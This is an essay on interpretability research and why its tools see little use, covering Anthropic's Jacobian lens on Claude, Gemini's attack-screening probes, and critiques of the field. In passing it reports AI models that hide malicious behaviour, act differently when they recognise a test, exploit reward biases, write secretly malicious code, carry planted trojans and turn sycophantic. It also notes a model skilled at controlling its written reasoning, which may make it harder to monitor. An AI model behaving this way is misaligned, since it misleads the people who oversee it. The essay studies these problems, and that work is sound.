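Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released on 1 September, devotes about four of its roughly 200 pages to the model's internals, under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment". In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its published reason was what models did in incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, not anything found with a probe or an autoencoder.

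The rating remained "low" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that it also remained "low" in the card for Mythos 5.2.

Mythos 5.1 gives Anthropic a reason to keep studying what happens inside its models. The model is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Monitoring the model's activations doesn't depend on what it writes.

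### Reading words from the middle of a model

A probe needs labelled examples, and someone must work out what an autoencoder's features mean. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, a method that produces a list of ordinary words instead, and tried it on Claude.

The method measures how a small change to the activations in one layer would affect what the model goes on to write. Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the activation vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ for the vector in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The lens for that layer is the average

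$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

taken over token positions and 1,000 varied prompts. To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's usual last step, which turns a vector into a score for each token. The top of the list shows which words that activation tends to make the model write, now or later.

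Averaging across many texts makes the list informative. In a single prompt, an activation might lead to the word "fake" for reasons specific to that prompt. If it would push the model towards "fake" across a thousand unrelated texts, it more plausibly represents the concept of fakeness.

In alignment tests, words such as "leverage", "manipulation", "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens even when they were not explicit in the output. Removing the representations of "fake" and "fictional" sometimes brought out hidden malicious behaviour. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 had found much the same with different tools, which makes both results more credible.

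Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on two models with known faults. For a model that researchers had trained to exploit biases in its reward system, the lens produced "reward" and "bias". For a model trained to write malicious code, it produced "secretly" and "trick". This is stronger evidence than a plausible list of words from an ordinary model, because the words could be checked against a known fault. But two models are a small sample, and faults that nobody introduced on purpose may be harder to detect.

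Gurnee and colleagues also used an insight about a model's internals to develop a new way to train, which is a third-level use. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the same situations without any interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens, and removing those representations largely undid the improvement. This was an experiment and isn't evidence that Anthropic trains its released models this way.

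The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, unless researchers extend it, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues say it only approximates the underlying structure. A person must also interpret the words it produces. For example, "fake" could refer to the whole scenario or to one suspicious email in it.

### Simple methods and full accounts

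None of these uses required a full account of how the model works, or even of a single circuit. A circuit may cover only one narrow task, and a company would still have to turn it into something that gives an answer for every request. A probe already does this, so engineers can compare its error rate and cost with those of the alternatives, and managers can approve it without understanding the network.

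The main scientific weakness of probes is that they don't show whether the model uses the information they find. This is a serious problem for an auditor asking why Claude refused to delete files, but it also matters less in a product. When Google screens requests with probes, it is judging the request, not the model, so the information only needs to be present in the model.

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and towards problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. The team now measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a larger goal. One possible proxy task is making a model that is being tested behave as if it were not. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the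 simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probes or reading the model's written reasoning, and trying more complex ones only after those fail.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness as an example because simple steering had worked better there than complex methods. Nanda also co-authored the Gemini probe paper, which fits this pragmatic approach well.

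A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the approach, arguing that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be used, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to justify their work in advance. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability research has overhead that prompting doesn't, so if both are judged by the same practical scores, the work that survives will be whatever scored well rather than what produced understanding.

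The history of probes gives the critics some support. Researchers introduced probes around 2016 to find out what information a network's layers contain, and Google was using them to screen requests about a decade later. A strict demand for practical results in 2016 might have counted against them. But Nanda's team hasn't abandoned curiosity-driven research. It recommends setting a time limit on such work and then checking the findings on a proxy task, a test that early work on probes might well have passed.

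### What outsiders can check

Almost all of this evidence comes from developers writing about their own models. They do publish unflattering results, such as the probe that missed 99% of attacks in long prompts and the weak predictions in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. But they don't have to report the methods that staff tried and dropped, so outsiders can't tell how often the tools are worth the effort. The accounts also come from only two companies, so readers can't learn from them what OpenAI does or whether smaller firms use model internals in their products.

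Outsiders can criticise a system card's reasoning, as *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* does. One of its concerns is that the AI systems that judged the model came largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Another is that Anthropic underestimates the model's awareness of being evaluated. Settling this second point would require measuring the model's activations, which only Anthropic can do.

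Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research, has Jacobian lens readouts for open models, and Kramár and colleagues also tested their probes on public datasets. Other researchers can therefore check whether the methods work in general, but not whether Anthropic's readings of Claude are right or how many attacks get past the probes in Gemini.

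## The reasons given for low uptake

Researchers disagree about why practitioners seldom use interpretability tools. Some blame the quality of the tools, while others blame the way researchers choose problems and judge results. Some critics think organisations should use different models or ask for fewer explanations. Most of these arguments appear in position papers, whose authors know the field well but have collected little data on uptake. Most of the evidence for or against them comes from studies done for other purposes.

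### Tools that don't help engineers

Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, reviewed over 300 works on the internal structure of neural networks and called the status quo "largely unproductive". They covered methods such as probes, concept directions and circuits but left out methods that explain an output by its inputs. Their verdict therefore doesn't apply to SHAP, the tool with the best evidence of use in finance.

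Räuker and colleagues mainly complain that researchers mistake hypotheses for conclusions. For example, a researcher might generate images that strongly activate one neuron, think they look like dogs, and conclude that the neuron detects dogs. A more careful researcher would check that the neuron responds more to photographs with dogs than to those without. Räuker and colleagues consider even this check too weak, because an engineer needs to use the finding, such as by editing the network so that its behaviour changes predictably.

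Räuker and colleagues also object to cherry-picking. Suppose a method clearly explains 5 neurons out of 100, and the paper shows only those 5. Readers will think well of the method, but an engineer who needs to understand the one neuron behind a fault has a 5% chance of getting an answer. Räuker and colleagues want researchers to test their methods on parts of a network picked at random or by someone trying to make the method fail.

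Many of the methods had worked only on small networks with simple tasks, such as reading handwritten digits, and some took experts many hours to apply. Researchers were often testing their methods where people needed them least, because such networks have few practical uses and a readable model can sometimes replace them.

Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey, made the same argument in a series of twelve essays that began with *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (scasper, 2023). For one essay, Casper looked up the four NeurIPS 2021 papers with "interpretability" in the title and thought that none tested its method in a way an engineer would find compelling. Four papers are too few to support a strong conclusion. Even if 40% of all interpretability papers had a compelling test, four picked at random would all lack one about 13% of the time ($0.6^4 \approx 0.13$).

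The essays also give more direct evidence for Casper's claim that the tools are weak. Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans, hidden triggers that make a network misbehave, and tested nine methods that generate images meant to reveal what a network responds to. People looked at the images and tried to identify each trigger in a multiple-choice test. Even with the better methods, they chose correctly less than half the time on average. Casper knew of no other tools suited to the task, because most only show how a network handles examples the user already has, and a user looking for an unknown trigger has no examples of it.

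This is good evidence that the tools of 2023 were poor at finding planted triggers. It is weaker evidence that they were poor at finding ordinary faults such as mislabelled training data, which influence functions had already helped to find.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that interpretability has improved models more often than critics admit. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find an image classifier that matched or beat the best of its time. Later, researchers discovered induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier passage like the current one and copy what followed it. This discovery led to better versions of a rival network design. Both insights changed models, which is the third level of uptake, but the people who acted on them were designing new kinds of network. An engineer at an insurance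 company might benefit from the better network without using an interpretability tool.

Potts also counts informal analysis, based partly on intuition and trial and error, as interpretability work. On that definition, nearly every successful diagnosis of a network counts as a success for interpretability, so the claim that interpretability helps could hardly be false. Critics such as Casper, however, ask whether the specialised tools help.

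Räuker and colleagues wrote that engineers rarely used these methods to evaluate or build systems. This is less true of the largest developers now, because Google has since put probes into Gemini and Anthropic has begun using model internals in its release audits.

### Incentives, test cases and access

Orgad and colleagues think the field has enough methods. They name three barriers that keep existing work from having practical effects: researchers' incentives, weaknesses in how they test methods, and difficulties with deployment.

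Researchers can publish a new method without demonstrating an application, and reviewers may dismiss work that does demonstrate one as "merely engineering". This explanation predicts many new methods and few applications. The audits fit that pattern, but most of the other explanations predict it too. Seeing what happens when someone rewards applications would be more informative.

*Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026) describes a small test of this kind. Srinivas helped to organise a NeurIPS 2023 workshop, "XAI in action", for which the organisers explicitly asked for applications. Few people submitted any, although one paper did use explanations to improve the manufacture of solar cells. The low response to this incentive is only weak evidence that incentives matter less than Orgad and colleagues think, because a workshop paper usually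 counts for little in an academic career and most projects would have had to start long before the organisers asked for papers. A better test would be for a major conference to give applications equal standing for several years.

Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning as a whole also rewards novelty. Practitioners still adopt its methods, so this incentive can't explain low uptake by itself. They point to a difference in feedback. A researcher proposing a new image classifier must show a gain on an established benchmark, which an engineer elsewhere can check. Interpretability has no agreed measure of success, so an engineer can't easily tell which of two new methods is better.

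The second barrier is how researchers test these methods. Many studies of language models examine how the model predicts a single next token, although people use these models to write whole paragraphs. Researchers also tend to compare interpretability methods only with each other, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". Suppose one method for making a chatbot more formal works 40% of the time, a second works 50%, and a one-line prompt works 80%. Comparing only the first two would favor the second, although the prompt is the better choice for anyone who needs a formal chatbot.

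As evidence that researchers often don't say how others could act on their findings, Orgad and colleagues cite reviews from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability. At least one reviewer flagged 21.8% of the submitted papers as insufficiently actionable. The figure depends on how many people reviewed each paper. If every paper had three reviewers who judged independently and were equally likely to object, the chance $p$ that any one of them objected would satisfy

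$$1-(1-p)^3=0.218,\qquad p\approx 0.08$$

The 21.8% figure could mean that an individual reviewer objected only about 8% of the time. But people who submit to a workshop on actionability are presumably trying to make their work actionable, so the share may be much higher in the rest of the field. The figure shows that the problem occurs even among people who care about it, but it isn't an estimate of how common it is.

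The third barrier is skill and access. Methods that study a model's internals require expert knowledge, specialised libraries and usually the model's weights. Many people want these methods because they worry about the most powerful models, whose owners often keep the weights private. If this barrier matters, these methods should be in use mainly at the companies that train the models. The published cases fit this well, since they come from Google and Anthropic. SHAP requires less skill and access, and it is common at UK financial firms.

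Access isn't enough, though. Google employs interpretability experts and owns its models' weights, yet most of the employees interviewed there about language-model data relied on spreadsheets.

Orgad and colleagues say the three barriers reinforce each other. If conferences don't reward practical tests, researchers run fewer of them, companies have less reason to deploy the methods, and researchers get little feedback from users. This is plausible, but it makes the barriers hard to separate. An outside observer can't tell whether a company ignores a method because nobody has compared it with prompting or because nobody on the staff knows how to run it.

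### Methods without a stated purpose

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the problem began earlier, when researchers developed methods before deciding what an explanation should achieve and how to tell whether it had done so. Better benchmarks won't help much if nobody has decided what they should measure.

An unclear purpose makes LIME hard to use well. LIME fits a simple model to cases similar to the one it is explaining, and someone has to choose how similar they must be. For example, if a credit score rises with income up to £40,000 and stays flat above that, a narrow choice for an applicant who earns £45,000 covers only the flat part, so income gets a weight of zero. A wider choice includes lower incomes, and the weight becomes positive. Both results are correct, but an applicant who wants to know whether a small raise would help needs the first, and an auditor checking whether the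 model generally favours higher earners needs the second. A user who doesn't know what the explanation is for can't choose sensibly between them.

In one questionnaire, 9 of the 34 respondents said it was unclear how to choose a method's parameters. Together, the respondents had used 40 different methods, which suggests that the field hasn't settled on many standard ones.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also complain that researchers rarely specify what a user can change after seeing an explanation, or who has the authority to change it. A doctor may notice that a model relies on something irrelevant and want to stop this, but have no way to retrain the model, and a more accurate explanation wouldn't provide one.

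*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* made a similar complaint in 2020. It argued that reliance on intuition had caused illusory progress, with heat maps and the study of single neurons as its main examples. It recommended that researchers turn their intuitions into concrete hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Moshkovitz and colleagues were still asking for falsifiable claims six years later, so publishing the advice has evidently not been enough to get most researchers to follow it.

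Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three objections. One is that many current methods are broken, so building foundations on them would be a mistake. They reply that they want clear goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about existing ones.

Another objection is that quick empirical work may help practitioners sooner than work on principles. Advocates of more principled research call this shortsighted, because better principles could eventually bring larger gains and save researchers from dead ends. That may be true, but they have no example of such a gain in explainability, while some banks already use SHAP. A bank with a faulty model this month has good reason to prefer an imperfect method to a framework that may take years to develop.

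The last objection is that theory can follow practice, as it did in deep learning. Their reply to this one is stronger. Deep learning researchers could see from benchmarks that their methods were improving, even when they couldn't explain why. Explainability researchers have no comparable signal, so they could spend ten years producing methods without learning which were better. But the reply doesn't apply where results are measurable. The engineers who built Gemini's probes could count missed attacks and false alarms, so they didn't need a theory of explanation to choose between two probes.

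Google DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders supports the view that evaluation criteria matter. Its interpretability team spent much of 2024 on them and judged progress largely by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activations from a few features. Nanda and colleagues now think they would have progressed much faster if they had measured performance on practical tasks. For instance, they had expected classifiers built from autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better, but the classifiers mostly didn't. The team is judging its own work in hindsight, but it had little reason to exaggerate the mistake.

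The pattern of use fits the theory less well. Feature attribution was more popular than counterfactual explanations in both the deployment interviews and the UK survey of financial firms. If a missing definition keeps people from using a method, the reverse should be true, because counterfactual explanations have a precise objective, while feature attribution, according to Moshkovitz and colleagues, has no agreed formal definition.

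They could reply that their argument is about whether explanations reliably help people, and that installing a popular library is no evidence that they do. That is reasonable, but it means that unclear goals explain poor results at the second and third levels better than they explain whether anyone runs a tool.

Srinivas, a co-author of the position paper, says the team also considered a more hopeful possibility, that impressive applications existed but stayed hidden inside companies. The questionnaire was meant to test this, but it couldn't do so very well because most respondents were academics.

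### How much room there is to help

Some explanations may fail because the task leaves them little to improve. Jessica, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about work with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun, proposes a way to check this before running a user study. The researcher first specifies a decision and how to score it, then calculates how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from seeing the details of each case:

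$$\text{largest gain}=\mathbb{E}[\text{score with the details}]-\mathbb{E}[\text{score of the best fixed decision}]$$

For example, suppose 80% of a lender's applicants would repay. An officer who approves everyone without reading the applications is right 80% of the time. If an ideal statistician who reads them all would be right 84% of the time, reading the applications improves accuracy by at most four percentage points.

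A SHAP chart can't raise that limit, because the software computes the chart from the application and the model's prediction, so the ideal statistician would learn nothing from it. The chart can only help a real officer use the application better. If officers already get 82% right, they can improve by at most two points, and an experiment with 1,000 decisions in each group could easily miss an improvement that small. Researchers might then wrongly blame the chart instead of the task.

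If this account is right, explanations should work better on tasks where people have more room to improve. In the experiment on credit refusals, however, the fuller explanations did the most harm on the decision where people had the most room to improve.

One reader of the post objected that an explanation can be valuable even if it lowers the score. The reader imagined software advising a student not to study physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the physics department mistreats women, she may enrol anyway because of values the software didn't take into account. Jessica agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the researcher has specified the decision wrongly, but doubted that most vague research on explanations was vague for this reason.

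### Using a readable model instead

Rudin argues for using inherently interpretable models in high-stakes decisions, which leads to a different conclusion about low uptake. If an interpretable model would work, a lender shouldn't need a post-hoc explanation tool, and researchers who improve such tools are helping organisations keep models they should replace.

Rudin's argument for using readable models instead of explaining complex ones might account for some of the low uptake, but it is more useful as advice about which model to choose. If it explained most of the low uptake, post-hoc tools should be rare for tabular data, where readable models work best. Yet SHAP is common at UK financial firms, which use a lot of tabular data, so many of them have evidently kept a complex model and added an explanation.

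The advice has also become harder to apply as language models have spread, because a bank can replace its credit model with a scorecard but can't replace a chatbot with one. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, accept that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for language models.

Some sceptics go further and say that no useful explanation of a very complex model is possible, because a faithful one would have to be almost as complex as the model. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. The comparison also suggests that a partial explanation can be useful. An engineer can remove a faulty input without fully understanding the model, just as a doctor can treat an infection without fully understanding the human body.

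### Meeting the same aims by other means

Krishnan argued in 2020 that people can often achieve the aims behind interpretability by other means. A hospital can run a trial to find out whether a diagnostic model is accurate. A lender worried about discrimination can compare its model's errors across groups of applicants. Neither has to understand how its model works internally. On this view, low uptake may be a sensible response to better alternatives, and there may be no gap for researchers to close.

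If this argument is right, organisations will prefer tests of behaviour when they have them. UK financial firms did rely more on outcome monitoring than on explanation tools in 2022. Potts, who is far more sympathetic to interpretability than Krishnan, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic in 2025. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. Nobody reported tracing the problem to a circuit or to particular activations.

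Potts argues that someone whose livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks should rely mainly on large teams trying to make the model misbehave, and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment for when such tests stop working. Writing in August 2025, before Anthropic published its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Potts also admits that interpretability had no clear success story in AI safety.

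The audit is the best available reply to Krishnan. Suppressing Claude's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour only slightly, but ordinary testing could not have ruled out a larger effect, because Claude might have behaved differently when it recognised a test. This reply matters much less for a credit model, which has no representation of being tested.

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, points out that the law requires lenders to be able to explain mortgage decisions, which prevents them from using models that nobody can see inside. A lender could meet this requirement with a readable model, though not by showing that its decisions are accurate on average. The law therefore creates demand for explanations, but not necessarily for new research tools.

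Responsibility can have a similar effect. Another reader of Jessica's post gave the example of a radiologist who is liable for mistakes and can choose whether to use an AI tool. The radiologist may reasonably avoid a black box, even one more accurate than the average expert, because "the machine said yes" is a poor excuse when something goes wrong. An explanation that lets the radiologist review the machine's reasoning could increase use of the tool, even if it didn't improve accuracy. But an unfaithful explanation would misrepresent that reasoning and only make the radiologist's excuse more convincing.

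### Research that needn't be useful yet

One defence of the field is that it is basic science, so it has not failed even though many of its tools go unused. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes this case with the history of glassmaking. By 1600, craftsmen in Murano, near Venice, were making lenses for spectacles. In 1609, Galileo used Murano glass to build a better telescope and showed Venetian senators that it could reveal ships long before the naked eye could see them. The senators doubled his salary. Galileo then pointed the telescope at the sky, with no practical reason to do so, and discovered the moons of Jupiter.

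Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity. For the first time, people have an example of intelligence besides their own, and they can take it apart and inspect every calculation. Studying it could help answer old questions about what thinking is, even if nobody sells a product based on the answers. Bau also values research that helps people learn from AI, such as the work that extracted new chess concepts, and considers this more important than using interpretability as a lie detector.

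If Bau is right, practical benefits should come late and in places nobody planned. The role of induction heads in later network designs is one example. Potts adds that people dismissed number theory as irrelevant until it became the basis of modern encryption. But a list like this includes only the fields that eventually became useful. The defence also has no deadline, so a critic could never show that the benefits had failed to arrive.

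Bau's story also supports the case for practical work. Galileo had good glass because craftsmen were making spectacles, and he heard about the telescope because a Dutch spectacle-maker had tried to patent one. A reader pointed out that Galileo had serious questions about astronomy and wasn't acting on a whim. Bau agreed and revised the post to mention the debate over whether the Earth orbits the Sun.

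Orgad and colleagues say they don't object to curiosity-driven research and only want to keep track of what the field's findings allow people to do. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt work that aims to understand how networks function. Curiosity is a much weaker defence against low uptake when a paper promises practical benefits, and Srinivas noticed that authors commonly justify a new method by mentioning high-stakes applications or users' trust.

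### Where the remedies conflict

If a lender put a SHAP chart beside every credit score and found that its staff never looked at the charts, each argument about low uptake would lead to different advice.

| Argument | What the lender should do |
|---|---|
| Räuker and colleagues, Casper | Plant a fault in a copy of the model and see whether the charts help anyone find it |
| Orgad and colleagues | Name the decision that the chart should change, and compare it with a simpler aid |
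| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Decide who needs an explanation and what that person can change, then choose a method |
| Rudin | Replace the model with a scorecard if it predicts about as well |
| Krishnan | Test the model's accuracy and fairness directly |

The lender could follow the first three pieces of advice together, although they differ on where to start. Anyone who tests a chart with planted faults has already decided that its purpose is to find faults. Such a test suits an auditor, but a chart could pass it and still be useless to a loan officer or an applicant. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore don't want a single benchmark for every purpose. Srinivas still hopes the field will one day agree on a shared challenge, as computer vision did with the image collection ImageNet.

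If the lender follows Rudin instead, much of the work on better charts becomes unnecessary. The lender would stop using SHAP, but its staff and applicants would understand its decisions better. A researcher who measured success by uptake of the tools would count this as a failure. Krishnan's advice might also end the use of SHAP, but it would keep the black box, which Rudin opposes. A report that the model is fair on average may be little comfort to an applicant who was wrongly refused.

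Researchers also disagree about comparisons with simple methods. Orgad and colleagues want interpretability methods to beat prompting and finetuning. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that a method can reveal real structure in a model without beating a simple method on a practical task. A company choosing a tool should probably use Orgad and colleagues' standard, since it gains nothing from structure it can't use. A funder of basic research has less reason to insist on the comparison.

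Critics also disagree about whether making a model more capable counts as a success. Orgad and colleagues want better performance as one of the results, and Potts advises the field to improve more models and rely less on AI safety as a justification. Räuker and colleagues want safety to be the main goal, because they worry that interpretability insights could make AI more powerful faster than people learn to oversee it. Using an interpretability tool to build a much more capable language model would answer the complaint that nobody uses these tools, but it would also be something Räuker and colleagues warn against.
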